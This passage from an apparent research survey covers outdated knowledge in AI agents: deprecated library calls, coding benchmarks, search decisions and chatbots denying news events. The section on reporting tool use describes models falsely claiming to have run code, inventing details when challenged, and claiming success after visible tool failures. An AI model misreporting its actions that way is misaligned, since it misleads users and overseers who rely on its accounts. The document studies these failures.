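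Another result shows that the models had the information they needed. Qi and colleagues built software that detects when a model's habits conflict with its tool list and then increases the weight the model gives to the tool definitions in its context. With this software, Llama's wrong choices on renamed tools fell from 50.4 to 8.6 percent.

Some models keep calling tools that are not there. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed every file and search tool from Nemotron-3 30B, a fairly small model, leaving only bash, a general tool for running commands. The model still called the kinds of tools it had learned in training. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 66 percent of its runs ended after such calls, and its success rate fell from 13.5 to 3.4 percent. The largest model in the same family, with 550 billion parameters,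 did better with bash alone than with the full set of tools. In *FrogNano* (2026), too, the larger model MiniMax-M2.5 scored 66.5 percent on both harnesses tested. Capable models can evidently adapt to an unfamiliar harness, though Ronacher's case shows that they do not always adapt in every detail.

Preferences also differ between models from different developers. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that GPT models prefer to change code with a patch in a particular format, while Grok-4.20 works better with separate tools for viewing and editing than with one that does both. The paper calls such preferences a by-product of training and advises developers to adapt the harness to them.

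Hardly any of this is strictly stale knowledge, because the remembered form was never correct for the tool being called. Pi's edit tool, for example, never looked like Claude Code's. More recent training would not necessarily help, since the newer models were the ones that failed in Ronacher's case. One form that may have gone out of date is old_str, which Claude Code's client accepts as well as old_string. Ronacher presumes that the shorter name dates from when Anthropic trained its models on an older, documented edit tool.

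A wrong argument can also come from a missing definition. The harness in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) gave models the names and descriptions of tools but no schemas. Models then guessed "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes", and some copied "param" from a placeholder in the instructions. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists another type of error, in which the model calls a tool that exists in a related software library but not in the harness. In the log of a failed run, all of these errors can look the same as the use of an outdated form.

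*StateMirror* (2026) confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls in 80,036 recorded runs of a coding agent, about one for every eight runs. Such calls can have many causes, so the figure does not show how many came from relying on memory.

### Reporting tool use that did not happen

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, yet it often claimed to have run Python code to get its answers. In one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT, and when the testers questioned such claims, it tended to defend them by making up more details. OpenAI (2025) built the released o3 to run Python and browse the web while reasoning, so the tested version may have learned to talk about running code even when it had no tool to do so. Transluce suggested that the false claims might also arise because OpenAI's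 system dropped the model's reasoning from the context between turns. Without a record of how it had reached an earlier answer, the model could only make up a plausible explanation when asked.

The harness can also create false reports. Gurram found that 13 older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5 percent of runs, depending on the model. Much of this happened because the harness was designed to let a model write a tool call and a final answer in a single output. The harness then accepted the answer, which contained invented data, and never ran the tool. Stopping the model's output after each tool call should prevent most such cases, as long as the stop works. *AgentRobustBench* cites a bug report in which a model wrote past the stopping point and made up the tool's response.

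Newer models still misreport what happened when a tool fails. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34 percent of its replies and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25 percent. These overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Neutral and merely urgent prompts produced almost no false claims, while prompts that asked the model to conceal the failure produced many. When a prompt forced a choice between fixed answers, three of the models falsely claimed success in 85 percent of replies. The tasks also differed between kinds of prompt, so the wording may not fully explain the contrast.

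Sethi and colleagues asked plain questions and got a similar result for visible failures. Under a prompt typical of deployed agents, 14.1 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies were dishonest, nearly always because the model presented a value that the tool had not supplied. No replies were dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3 percent were when it reported success with the value blacked out. Together the two studies suggest that a model usually reports a failure if the context marks it clearly and the user does not push for an answer.

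None of these false reports comes from old knowledge, because even a model trained on yesterday's news could learn only from its context whether a tool had just run. Better instructions can help the model use that context. When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had worked, dishonest replies fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. For a user who needs to be certain, the harness's log of executed calls is better evidence than the model's account.

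## How often do models write code for an outdated interface?

Outdated code for a software library usually worked once, and years of published examples still contain it, whereas a faulty tool call often has a form that was never right for that tool. Small and older models often write outdated code. The best agents of late 2026 pass nearly every task in the public tests that come closest to measuring this problem, though those tests miss some of the errors.

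### Removed, modified and new functions

When developers remove a function from a library, a model that learned the old version still calls it. The program stops with an error at that line, so the mistake is easy to notice. The replacement is often a function the model has already learned.

A modified function stays in the library, but its arguments, its results or sometimes its name change. This is harder for a model because most of what it remembers about the function is still right, and it repeats the outdated detail along with the rest. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python charting library. In version 0.13.0, the arguments bw_method and bw_adjust replace the older bw. When asked for a chart in that version, GPT-4o mini chose the right function but used the old argument, writing bw=1.5.

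A model's training data doesn't include functions that developers added to a library after the training cutoff. Unless the user asks for a new function, the model will call an older one or write its own version, and the code will often work. The user then sees no error but misses the improvement. If the user asks for the new function by name, the model has to guess its arguments.

A removal from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, shows the simplest case in full. SciPy builds on another library, NumPy, which has a function called histogram that counts how many values fall into each of several ranges. SciPy's main module used to import all of NumPy's main functions, so programmers could also reach this one as scipy.histogram. A model that learned from their code may write:

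```python
import scipy

counts, edges = scipy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 3, 5], bins=4)
```

In an old installation this returns the counts 1, 2, 1 and 1. Gommers (2019), in *Deprecation of NumPy functions in SciPy root namespace*, quotes Eric Larson's June 2019 proposal to deprecate the borrowed functions and remove them in version 1.6. The SciPy developers removed them in version 1.12.0 but forgot to list the removal in that version's release notes. They listed it in the notes for 1.13.0 instead, with the advice to use the functions directly from NumPy.

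In a current installation, Python stops at the second line of code with an AttributeError, which reports that the scipy module has no attribute called "histogram". The correct version differs only in the module:

```python
import numpy as np

counts, edges = np.histogram([1, 2, 2, 3, 5], bins=4)
```

np.histogram is a standard NumPy function, so a model that makes this mistake has almost certainly learned it too and used the wrong one of the two forms.

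### Writing code from memory

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often models call deprecated functions instead of their replacements. They listed 145 such pairs from eight Python libraries and found 28,125 pieces of public code that called a function from one of the pairs. They cut each piece off just before the call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5, write the next line.

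Depending on the model, 9 to 23 percent of completions called either the deprecated function or its replacement. Of these, 25 to 38 percent called the deprecated one. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives deprecated calls in about 3 to 8 percent of all completions. Wang and colleagues did not judge whether the completions that called something else were correct.

The surrounding code made a large difference. When the original programmer had used the deprecated function, 70 to 90 percent of the models' relevant calls used it too, compared with 9 to 18 percent when the programmer had used the replacement. The models had evidently learned both forms and mostly followed the surrounding code, so an agent working in an old project may keep writing old calls even if its training data covers the new ones.

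Rates also varied by library. They were around 20 percent or lower for NumPy and scikit-learn but about 50 to 70 percent for PyTorch, a machine learning library. PyTorch's makers had moved many linear algebra functions to a new submodule, torch.linalg, without changing how programmers used them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code therefore gave models few clues about whether to use the old or new version. This explains only part of the variation, because old and new code had the least in common for seaborn, and its rates still ranged from about 20 to 60 percent.

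Models often fail to write working code for a particular library version even when the user states it. Misra and colleagues tested models on 328 programming problems covering 26 Python libraries, stating the version in each problem. The versions dated from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. The researchers ran each solution against hidden tests in the stated version. The largest models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o1, solved 48 to 51 percent of the problems.

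Models also failed through ordinary programming mistakes, so the other half doesn't show how often they wrote outdated code. Comparing the kinds of change is more informative. Problems that needed a newly added feature were the hardest, with 25 to 50 percent solved at the first attempt. Models solved 55 to 65 percent of problems where a function's behavior had changed.

Supplying documentation raised the scores of many models by up to about ten points. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with documentation, at 59.4 percent. Showing a model the error from a simple test and letting it try again often helped more. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, rose from 44 to 68 percent.

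### Writing code with the change explained

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a change made after their training if the prompt explains it. They collected 270 updates to eight Python libraries from versions released after December 2023: 45 deprecations or removals, 128 modifications and 97 additions. SciPy accounts for 118 of them. They then asked eleven models with earlier cutoffs to write a short example program for each update.

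In the simplest condition, the prompt described the change in a sentence or two, for instance that scipy.histogram was gone and numpy.histogram should take its place. In another condition, the prompt also included the function's official documentation, with its arguments and usage notes. Ashik and colleagues report two rates:

adoption rate = programs that use the update at least partly ÷ all programs

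executable rate = programs that use the update and run without an error ÷ programs that use the update at least partly

The researchers ran the programs in the library version that introduced the update. They used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each program used the update, and its judgments matched their own in 91.4 percent of 1,000 sampled programs.

With only a description, the average adoption rate was 74.64 percent and the average executable rate 42.55 percent. Documentation raised them to 92.87 and 66.36 percent. In the abstract, Ashik and colleagues present the 42.55 percent as a share of all the generated code, but by their own definition it leaves out every program that ignored the update. The share of all programs that used the update and ran is lower. It can be worked out from their published counts:

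| Kind of change | Description only | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed | 31 percent | 73 percent | 78 percent |
| Modified | 35 percent | 50 percent | 59 percent |
| Added | 33 percent | 61 percent | 73 percent |
| All 2,970 programs | 34 percent | 58 percent | 67 percent |

Documentation more than doubled the success rate for removals, probably because the model often already knows the replacement function and only has to be pointed to it. It helped much less with modifications. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most strongly with what the model remembers. Additions, the hardest kind in *GitChameleon 2.0*, came second here, perhaps because a model with documentation can copy the details of a function it has never seen.

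For the last column, the model was instructed to reason about the documentation before writing code, then check its draft and rewrite it if necessary. The checklist for a removed function, for example, included whether the old function was absent and whether the code used any invented arguments. The paper calls this check self-reflection, and the model did not run the code during it.

Reasoning alone barely helped. With self-reflection added, the average executable rate rose from 66.36 to about 73.9 percent, a relative gain of 11.33 percent.

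The gains varied widely between models. On modified functions, self-reflection and reasoning together produced 137 more working programs, 60 of them from CodeLlama 13B, which had done unusually badly without them. On new functions, the four DeepSeek-R1 models accounted for 101 of the 123 extra working programs. GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the test, gained 9 programs on modified functions and 11 on new ones.

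Even with this help, 976 programs failed, including 195 in which the model had not used the update at all. GPT-5 mini sorted these 195 failures and found that 42.1 percent ignored what the update required, 16.4 percent used only the old function and 12.3 percent mixed old and new. Among those where the update was a new function, 63 percent involved a function the model had invented.

The other 781 programs used the update but did not run. Wrong arguments caused 26.6 percent of these failures, and false assumptions about the function's behavior, such as what it returns, caused 16 percent. Another 47.9 percent were unrelated to the update, mostly syntax errors and similar mistakes.

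Calls that were clearly old therefore appeared in about 56 failed programs, or 2 percent of all 2,970 programs. Old knowledge probably caused some of the other failures too. For example, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the documentation for numpy.unique_values, which NumPy added in version 2.0.0. The model called the older numpy.unique and used "unique_values" only as a variable name. The researchers counted this as ignoring the update, although the model had clearly fallen back on old knowledge.

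It is unclear how many of the failures come from outdated knowledge, because Ashik and colleagues did not test the models on the same task with unchanged functions, and small models write a lot of broken code anyway. The executable rate may also overstate correctness, since a program can run without an error and still give the wrong result.

All eleven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Ten are open models with between 1.3 and 34 billion parameters, or weights, and the other is GPT-4o mini, whose training data ends in October 2023. The models have to predate the interface changes, but the test would work equally well with a newer model and newer changes. Small models remain common in this research. For example, *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used models of at most 3 billion parameters to test methods for editing outdated functions out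 of a model's weights.

### Frontier models in late 2026

The best public evidence about newer models comes from the makers of web frameworks, collections of ready-made code for building websites. Vercel, which makes the Next.js framework, publishes regularly updated results for coding agents. Each agent attempts the same tasks with and without an AGENTS.md file, a text file that coding agents read at the start of a session. In these tests, the file gives the agent access to documentation that comes with Next.js.

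| Model | Without the documentation file | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82 percent | 100 percent |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 75 percent | 93 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (last run in April 2026) | 43 percent | 75 percent |
| Kimi K2.5 (last run in April 2026) | 18 percent | 46 percent |

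GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 100 percent without the file. Progress has been fast. In a January 2026 experiment described in Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, an agent without documentation passed only 53 percent of the tasks.

However, the table exaggerates the gap between old and new models. Next.js does not rerun superseded agents, and it counts tasks added since their last run as failures. Eight superseded agents scored exactly 75 percent with the file, which suggests many of them had never attempted the other quarter of the tasks. Comparing the two columns for a single model is more reliable. Documentation added 32 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nothing for the leading models, which had no room to improve.

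Next.js also counts a task as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded on half of them would pass about 94 percent of the tasks (1 − 0.5⁴). An agent can therefore get a perfect score despite failing a fair number of attempts.

Nuxt, another web framework, reports first-attempt results separately in its *AI Agent Evaluations*. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on the first try in 97 percent of tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra in 84 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 75 percent. The figures suggest that the leading models seldom need more than one attempt, though Nuxt does not say whether the agents had documentation.

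A coding agent may score well without documentation even if the model doesn't remember the current interface. It can usually read the installed library and run its own program, so it may start with an outdated call and correct it before it finishes. The user gets the same result, but it takes more time and money. An agent that cannot run code would probably score lower.

Tests that only check whether a program works can also fail to reveal that a model does not know a function. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) looked for such gaps in models' knowledge of Ruby on Rails, a long-established web framework. They wrote 21 tasks, each with a neat solution that uses one particular Rails function, but did not name the function in the task. A model could pass by using that function or by writing equivalent code from scratch.

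In September 2026, Kryukov and Petrov reported that Claude Fable 5.1 solved the task in 58 of 63 runs (92 percent) but came up with the intended function unprompted in only 26 (41 percent), the highest rate so far. The other models, in their August report, did so in 8 to 35 percent of runs. With the Rails guides and documentation, GPT-5.6 Luna used the intended functions more often, but its success rate hardly changed.

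Many of these lapses are not due to outdated knowledge. The function quote_column_name is nearly as old as the part of Rails it belongs to, and no earlier model had mentioned it unprompted. But a test of whether code works would also miss cases where a model doesn't know a function because it is too new. The near-perfect scores on the Next.js and Nuxt tasks are therefore better evidence about removed and modified functions than about new ones that a model could do without.

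### Code that is too new for the project

A model can also call a function newer than the library version a project has installed. Teams often stay on an older version because upgrading would break other parts of their program. If a model writes numpy.unique_values for a project on NumPy 1.26, Python reports a missing attribute, just as it does for scipy.histogram in a new installation. This can happen even when SciPy is up to date, since SciPy 1.13.0 works with NumPy versions from 1.22.4 up to 2.0.0.

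PyTorch's least-squares function, which fits a line or curve to data, illustrates both errors. PyTorch's developers introduced torch.linalg.lstsq in version 1.9 and deprecated torch.lstsq.

| Installed version of PyTorch | torch.lstsq | torch.linalg.lstsq |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.8 | Works | Fails: too new |
| From 1.9 until the removal of the old function | Works, but deprecated | Works |
| After the removal | Fails: too old | Works |

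A programmer can guard against the mismatch by checking the library's version. One function that Wang and colleagues collected checks that PyTorch is at least version 1.9.0 before it calls torch.linalg.lstsq. Some replacements, such as numpy.histogram, need no such check. It works whether or not SciPy still has its own copy, so a model can safely use it in old and new projects.

The reverse error, writing code for a newer version than the one installed, happens because the model doesn't know which version the project uses, not because its knowledge is stale. More recent training data may make this error more common, since the model learns functions that older projects don't have. Documentation for the latest version carries the same risk.

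No study in this field gives a separate rate for the reverse error, writing code that is too new for the version in use. *GitChameleon 2.0* comes closest, because its problems specify older versions and most of the models had probably also seen later ones. A model could fail by writing code that was too old or too new for the stated version, and the success rates of 48 to 51 percent don't separate the two. The prompts also gave the version number, which an agent has to look up in an ordinary project.

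## How does an agent find out that its knowledge is out of date?

An agent can't find outdated knowledge by going over its own memory, because nothing in its weights marks a fact as old. The correction has to start from something in the context. When all goes well, it takes six steps:

1. A signal suggests that the agent's knowledge may be out of date.
2. The agent decides to check.
3. It chooses a source.
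4. It makes sure that the source describes the version in use.
5. It revises its belief.
6. It tells the user what it found.

An agent can fail at any of these steps. Most of the research concerns the decision to check, because the agent often has to make it before it has any proof that its knowledge is wrong.

### What can alert an agent

An agent can see some signs that its knowledge is out of date before it acts. If the prompt includes today's date, the agent can work out how long ago its training ended, but not what has changed since. A version number is more specific. If an agent remembers nothing later than version 15 of a framework and finds version 16 in the project, it has missed at least one major release.

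Other signals come after the agent has acted on what it remembers. A failed import can mean that the code doesn't match the installed library, but a misspelled name or a missing package causes the same error. A deprecation warning is more helpful because it appears while the old call still works and often names the replacement. However, it is easy to miss because Python, by default, displays these warnings only for calls in the main program file.

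A user's objection is harder to weigh because users are sometimes wrong, but an agent can treat it as a reason to check without first deciding who is right. Gemini 3 instead argued with Karpathy about the year until he turned on its search tool.

Coding agents seldom consult documentation, even after an outright failure. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined what agents did first after a failure in 2,034 episodes. They read documentation in 109 (5.4 percent), read code in 631, repeated the same action in 404 and made a direct edit in 312. In another 318, they made no attempt to recover within the period studied. Many programming failures are unrelated to outdated interfaces, and reading code is often a sensible response. Repeating the action makes sense after a temporary fault such as a lost connection, but it does not help when a function is missing.

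### Sources, from most to least direct

Fewer steps between a source and the running system mean fewer chances for error. For a software library, this puts the sources in the following order.

| Source | What it reflects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Running the call in the project | What the installed system does now | Can have side effects, and a call that runs may still be wrong |
| The installed package's own code | The exact version in use | Often doesn't explain what a function is for |
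| Documentation for the installed version | The makers' account of that version | Can have gaps and mistakes |
| The latest official documentation | The newest version | The project may use an older one |
| Tutorials and forum answers from a web search | Whatever version the writer used | Often gives no version or date |
| The model's memory | The period before the cutoff | Shows no sign of its age |

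The ranking is for settling disagreements between sources, and an agent need not consult them in this order. Running code can show that a guess fails, for example, but the agent needs a source such as release notes to learn about a function it has never encountered.

An online service has no installed package to inspect, so its response to a test request is the most direct evidence. For example, an agent can check whether Anthropic's API still accepts the temperature setting by sending one request that includes it, in the API version that the project uses. For news, the date on an article shows how current the information is, as a version number does for a package.

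To find out which version of a package is installed, an agent should check the version recorded in the installed package itself. A project's configuration file often gives only a range of acceptable versions, and the online documentation usually opens at the latest version.

### One agent and one unfamiliar function

Suppose an agent with training data up to mid-2025 is working on an online shop built with Next.js. The framework stores data to avoid fetching it again for every visitor, and programmers can tag the stored data. The user asks the agent to call updateTag whenever staff change a price, so that the new price appears immediately. In January 2026, Vercel listed updateTag among the Next.js 16 functions that were not in current models' training data.

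The agent doesn't remember a function called updateTag, so it decides to check whether one exists. Next.js developers keep adding functions, so a gap in the agent's memory is weak evidence that the function doesn't exist, and checking takes seconds. Without checking, the agent could tell the user that updateTag doesn't exist, or use revalidateTag, a similar function it does remember, without mentioning the substitution.

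The agent first checks the installed package, which is version 16. It searches the package's code for updateTag and finds it among the functions that a program can import. This confirms that the function exists but doesn't show how to use it, so the agent opens the version 16 documentation and checks that the page matches the installed version. There it learns that updateTag makes the stored data expire immediately and works only inside a Server Action, a function that runs on the server when, for example, someone submits a form.

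The same documentation also shows that revalidateTag now expects a second argument and that the form the agent remembers is deprecated. The agent would not have found this by testing alone, because a deprecated call still works.

The agent has two new beliefs, both limited to this version of the framework. It writes the code, runs it and tells the user that it used updateTag, that the function is newer than its training data, and that it followed the documentation for the installed version. Naming the documentation lets the user judge how far to trust the result.

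If the project had used Next.js 15, the search of the installed package would not have found updateTag, even though the latest online documentation describes it. An agent that skipped the version check would have written code that failed. The agent should report that updateTag exists but the project needs an upgrade to use it.

### When is it worth checking?

An agent that looked up every fact would be slow and expensive. A simple rule is to weigh the chance that a fact has changed against the time and money needed to check it.

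Let h be the probability that a fact changes in any given month, and t the number of months since the model learned it. The fact survives one month with probability 1 − h and all t months with probability (1 − h)^t, so:

chance that it has changed = 1 − (1 − h)^t

The monthly rates below are illustrative.

| Kind of fact | Chance of change per month (h) | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
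|---|---|---|---|---|
| A basic function of an old, stable library | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| A detail of a library under active development | 3 percent | 17 percent | 42 percent | 52 percent |
| The newest model from an AI company | 10 percent | 47 percent | 85 percent | 92 percent |

Checking pays when:

chance that it has changed × cost of an error > cost of looking

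Suppose that a wrong call leads to ten minutes of debugging and a look at the documentation takes twenty seconds. After 18 months, the library under active development has a 42 percent chance of having changed, so the expected loss from not looking is about four minutes, and the agent should look. Checking saves time on average whenever the chance of a change exceeds 3.3 percent (20 seconds divided by 600). The actively developed library passes that point after little more than a month, and the stable function after almost three years.

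The formula assumes that changes arrive at a steady rate, but software makers tend to save them for major releases. A version number can therefore be better evidence of change than the number of months that have passed. The rule also assumes that a check would reveal the change, but it may not if a search returns old pages. The time t should be counted from the effective cutoff for the subject, which may be well before the published cutoff.

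If a model takes the present to be the month of its cutoff, t is zero. The formula then gives every fact a zero chance of having changed, so checking is never worthwhile, however serious an error would be. Anthropic's published prompts give Claude the two dates needed to calculate t, its reliable knowledge cutoff and the current date. But a date in the prompt may not be enough. In tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, it hardly affected the year implied by models' verbs. Even after training on text with shifted years, only one of eight models matched the intended year on the verb test. Neither experiment involved decisions to look something up.

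### Why some chatbots denied Maduro's capture

Early on January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern Time, a reporter asked the free versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. The table shows the results from WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*.

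| Chatbot | Knowledge cutoff | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | September 2024 | "That didn't happen" |
| Perplexity | Unclear which model answered | Denied the invasion and the capture |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | Had no information, then searched and gave a correct summary |
| Gemini 3 | January 2025 | Correct, with 15 sources |

WIRED called the denials "expected behavior" for models whose training data ended long before the event. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), arguing that if cutoffs were the real limit, the answers would be consistently out of date. But when the center put WIRED's question to ChatGPT on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in the two days between the tests, so the center attributed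 the denials to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

The retest is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom WIRED had interviewed, tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after the first test and wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that OpenAI had apparently already patched the problem. Commenters under Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* also got correct answers that afternoon. If OpenAI changed something, the later answers reflect that fix rather than an inconsistent decision. There was also far more news coverage to find by January 5. To show inconsistency, someone would have had to ask ChatGPT the same question many times on the morning of the first test.

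WIRED's comparison is better evidence for the Tow Center's view. Claude and Gemini had cutoffs about a year before the raid and still answered correctly, because they searched. A patch within hours would also support that view, since it could hardly have involved retraining. ChatGPT's training data contained nothing about the raid because of its cutoff, and the user got a wrong answer because ChatGPT didn't search. Neither fact explains why it flatly denied the event, since Claude, with a similar gap in its knowledge, began by saying that it had no information.

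In Perplexity's case, the mistake came before the model saw the question. A spokesperson told WIRED that the system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a "lower-tier model". The Tow Center explains that chatbot companies commonly use automated routing to decide which questions get a live search, because searching costs money and takes time, and that they don't disclose how the routing works. The software around the model may therefore control whether the agent checks live sources. Perplexity's reply also described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", so the model may have had search results from before the raid.

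WIRED advised users to assume that a chatbot's information is likely to be out of date. The Tow Center objected that users can't see or control whether a question is routed to live search. In its view, a company that advertises live search but doesn't use it for a plain question about the news has sold a defective product.

### A skill that agents left unopened

Coding agents also have to decide when to consult documentation. Vercel's January 2026 experiment compared a skill containing the Next.js documentation with an index of the documentation files in AGENTS.md. The agent could load the skill if it thought the skill would help, whereas it saw the index at every step. Vercel reports results only from a test set it had revised to include functions missing from models' training data.

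| Setup | Builds | Passes code checks | Behaves correctly | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84 percent | 95 percent | 63 percent | 53 percent |
| Skill | 84 percent | 89 percent | 58 percent | 53 percent |
| Skill with an instruction to use it | 95 percent | 100 percent | 84 percent | 79 percent |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

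In 56 percent of cases the agent never opened the skill, and the skill did not improve results overall. When Vercel added an instruction to explore the project and then load the skill, the agent did so more than 95 percent of the time and the pass rate rose to 79 percent.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. When the agent was told that it "MUST" invoke the skill, it read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In a task about a new way of storing results, it wrote the page correctly but left out a required change to the configuration file. When it was told to explore the project first, it wrote the page correctly and made the change.

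Vercel gives three reasons why the index worked. The agent doesn't have to decide whether to look anything up, it has the information at every step, and it doesn't have to choose between reading the documentation first and reading the project first.

The figures support the first reason only in part. Getting the agent to open the skill raised the pass rate from 53 to 79 percent. The remaining 21 points can't come from skipped lookups, because by then the agent was opening the skill nearly every time. The index also left the agent with a decision, since its 8 kilobytes only listed where each documentation file was and the agent still had to open the right one. The index came with an instruction to prefer lookups over training knowledge, which may account for some of the gain.

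It is also odd that the skill had no effect on the pass rate by default. The agent opened it in 44 percent of cases, and if it had helped as much in those cases as it did later, the pass rate should have risen by about 12 points. Perhaps the agent opened it mostly for tasks where it made no difference.

Chance is another possible explanation, because the test was probably small. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 19. Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract an agent, since correct behavior fell from 63 to 58 percent, but if there were 19 tasks, that drop would be a single task. The gap between no documentation and the index would be nine tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

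Vercel was also testing its own framework on tasks it wrote and revised, and it doesn't name the model. It had expected the skill to outperform the file, which counts in the result's favor. The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* repeats Vercel's figures and adds no test of its own. The result may also be out of date, since the leading agents of late 2026 pass all of Vercel's current tasks without the file.

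### An instruction to search first

In its chat apps, Anthropic has also tried to stop Claude from deciding for itself whether to search. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial copy of the April 2026 prompt, opens its rules of behavior with a section labelled "search_first", which includes the instruction "For any factual question about the present-day world, Claude must search before answering." *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), another unofficial copy dated five days later, has the same wording.

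The section lists prices, laws, office holders and the newest product in a category as facts that cannot come from training data. It also warns that "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search." This is sound advice because a model's confidence reflects how well its training text supported a claim. If an office holder had ten years of coverage, the model is confident that person is still in office even if a successor took over last week. A model that follows the section only has to recognize that a question is about the present, without estimating h or t in the formula.

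*Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* includes this line about searching the user's past conversations: "An unnecessary search is cheap; a missed one costs the person real effort." The reasoning applies equally well to web search.

The prompt that Anthropic published for Opus 4.7 has no "search_first" section and refers the user to web search instead. The two versions are compatible if Anthropic adds that section only when search is on. That would fit Claude Fable 5.1's description to Willison of unpublished blocks for specific features, including web search guidelines.

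The instruction may have been temporary. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* compares two more unofficial copies. The instruction was apparently still in the prompt for Opus 4.8, along with a new rule against ending a reply by offering to search for something the user had already asked for. The copy for Claude Fable 5 doesn't contain the instruction. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to search without being told, moved the instruction elsewhere or decided that it caused too many searches.

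### How often do models search when they should?

Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), several models received the same 1,000 user prompts, and GPT searched for 140 of them while Claude searched for 825. These counts don't show which model's search rate was more appropriate, because many prompts need no search. The difference could come from training, from instructions like "search_first" or from both. Search rates have risen over time on all the platforms studied.

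*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models on questions that clearly did or did not need a search. Some were about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, and others were general questions with well-known answers. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did well. They searched for 90 to 92 percent of the news questions but only 2 of 200 general ones, and with search they answered 83 percent of the news questions correctly. With search turned off, the five models declined to answer 43 to 77 percent of the news questions, so they still tried to answer many that they could not have known the answers to.

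The study found that these decisions depended partly on how a question was worded. That matters because questions about recent news tend to sound time-sensitive, whereas a request for code or medical advice may not. *LLMLagBench* warns that models with search may not recognize a question as time-sensitive unless its wording indicates this, such as a request for health advice where medical knowledge has recently changed. This is more worrying because *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that ChatGPT searches less often for health questions than for travel questions.

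Some models search both too much and too little. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined two research models with 7 billion parameters, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, on questions that need several facts. The models could have answered correctly from memory in 20.2 and 27.7 percent of the steps where they searched. In the steps where they relied on memory, 63 and 34 percent of what they wrote was wrong, though some of those errors may have been mistakes in reasoning rather than missed searches. The questions were not chosen for facts that had changed, so the results concern how well a model recognizes what it knows, not whether it recognizes what is out of date.

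Wu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model, rewarding it only if its answer was correct and it had been confident in its searches. Errors in steps without a search fell from 42 to 35 percent. Unnecessary searches fell only from 21 to 20 percent.

Searching takes time and money, and it can also lead a model to answer a question when it would otherwise have correctly said "I don't know". Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Allowing searches raised correct answers to the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, a relative gain of 24 percent. But the rate at which models correctly declined to answer fell by a relative 12.8 percent. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for more than half of that drop. Its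 rate fell by 33 percentage points, while the other eight models' rates fell by about 2.5 on average.

OpenAI's o4-mini gained most from its first search and stopped improving after about seven, though its costs kept rising up to the limit of 19 searches. This suggests that an agent looking for a function that may not exist should stop after a few well-chosen searches. Xie and colleagues also found that models more reliably declined to answer when the search results contained a direct statement that the question had no answer. A release note recording the function's removal could help in the same way.

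### Time that passes during a session

Information in the context can also go out of date. Suppose an agent finds two free seats on a flight, and three hours later the user asks whether they are still available. The earlier result is still in the conversation, but it no longer shows how many seats are left.

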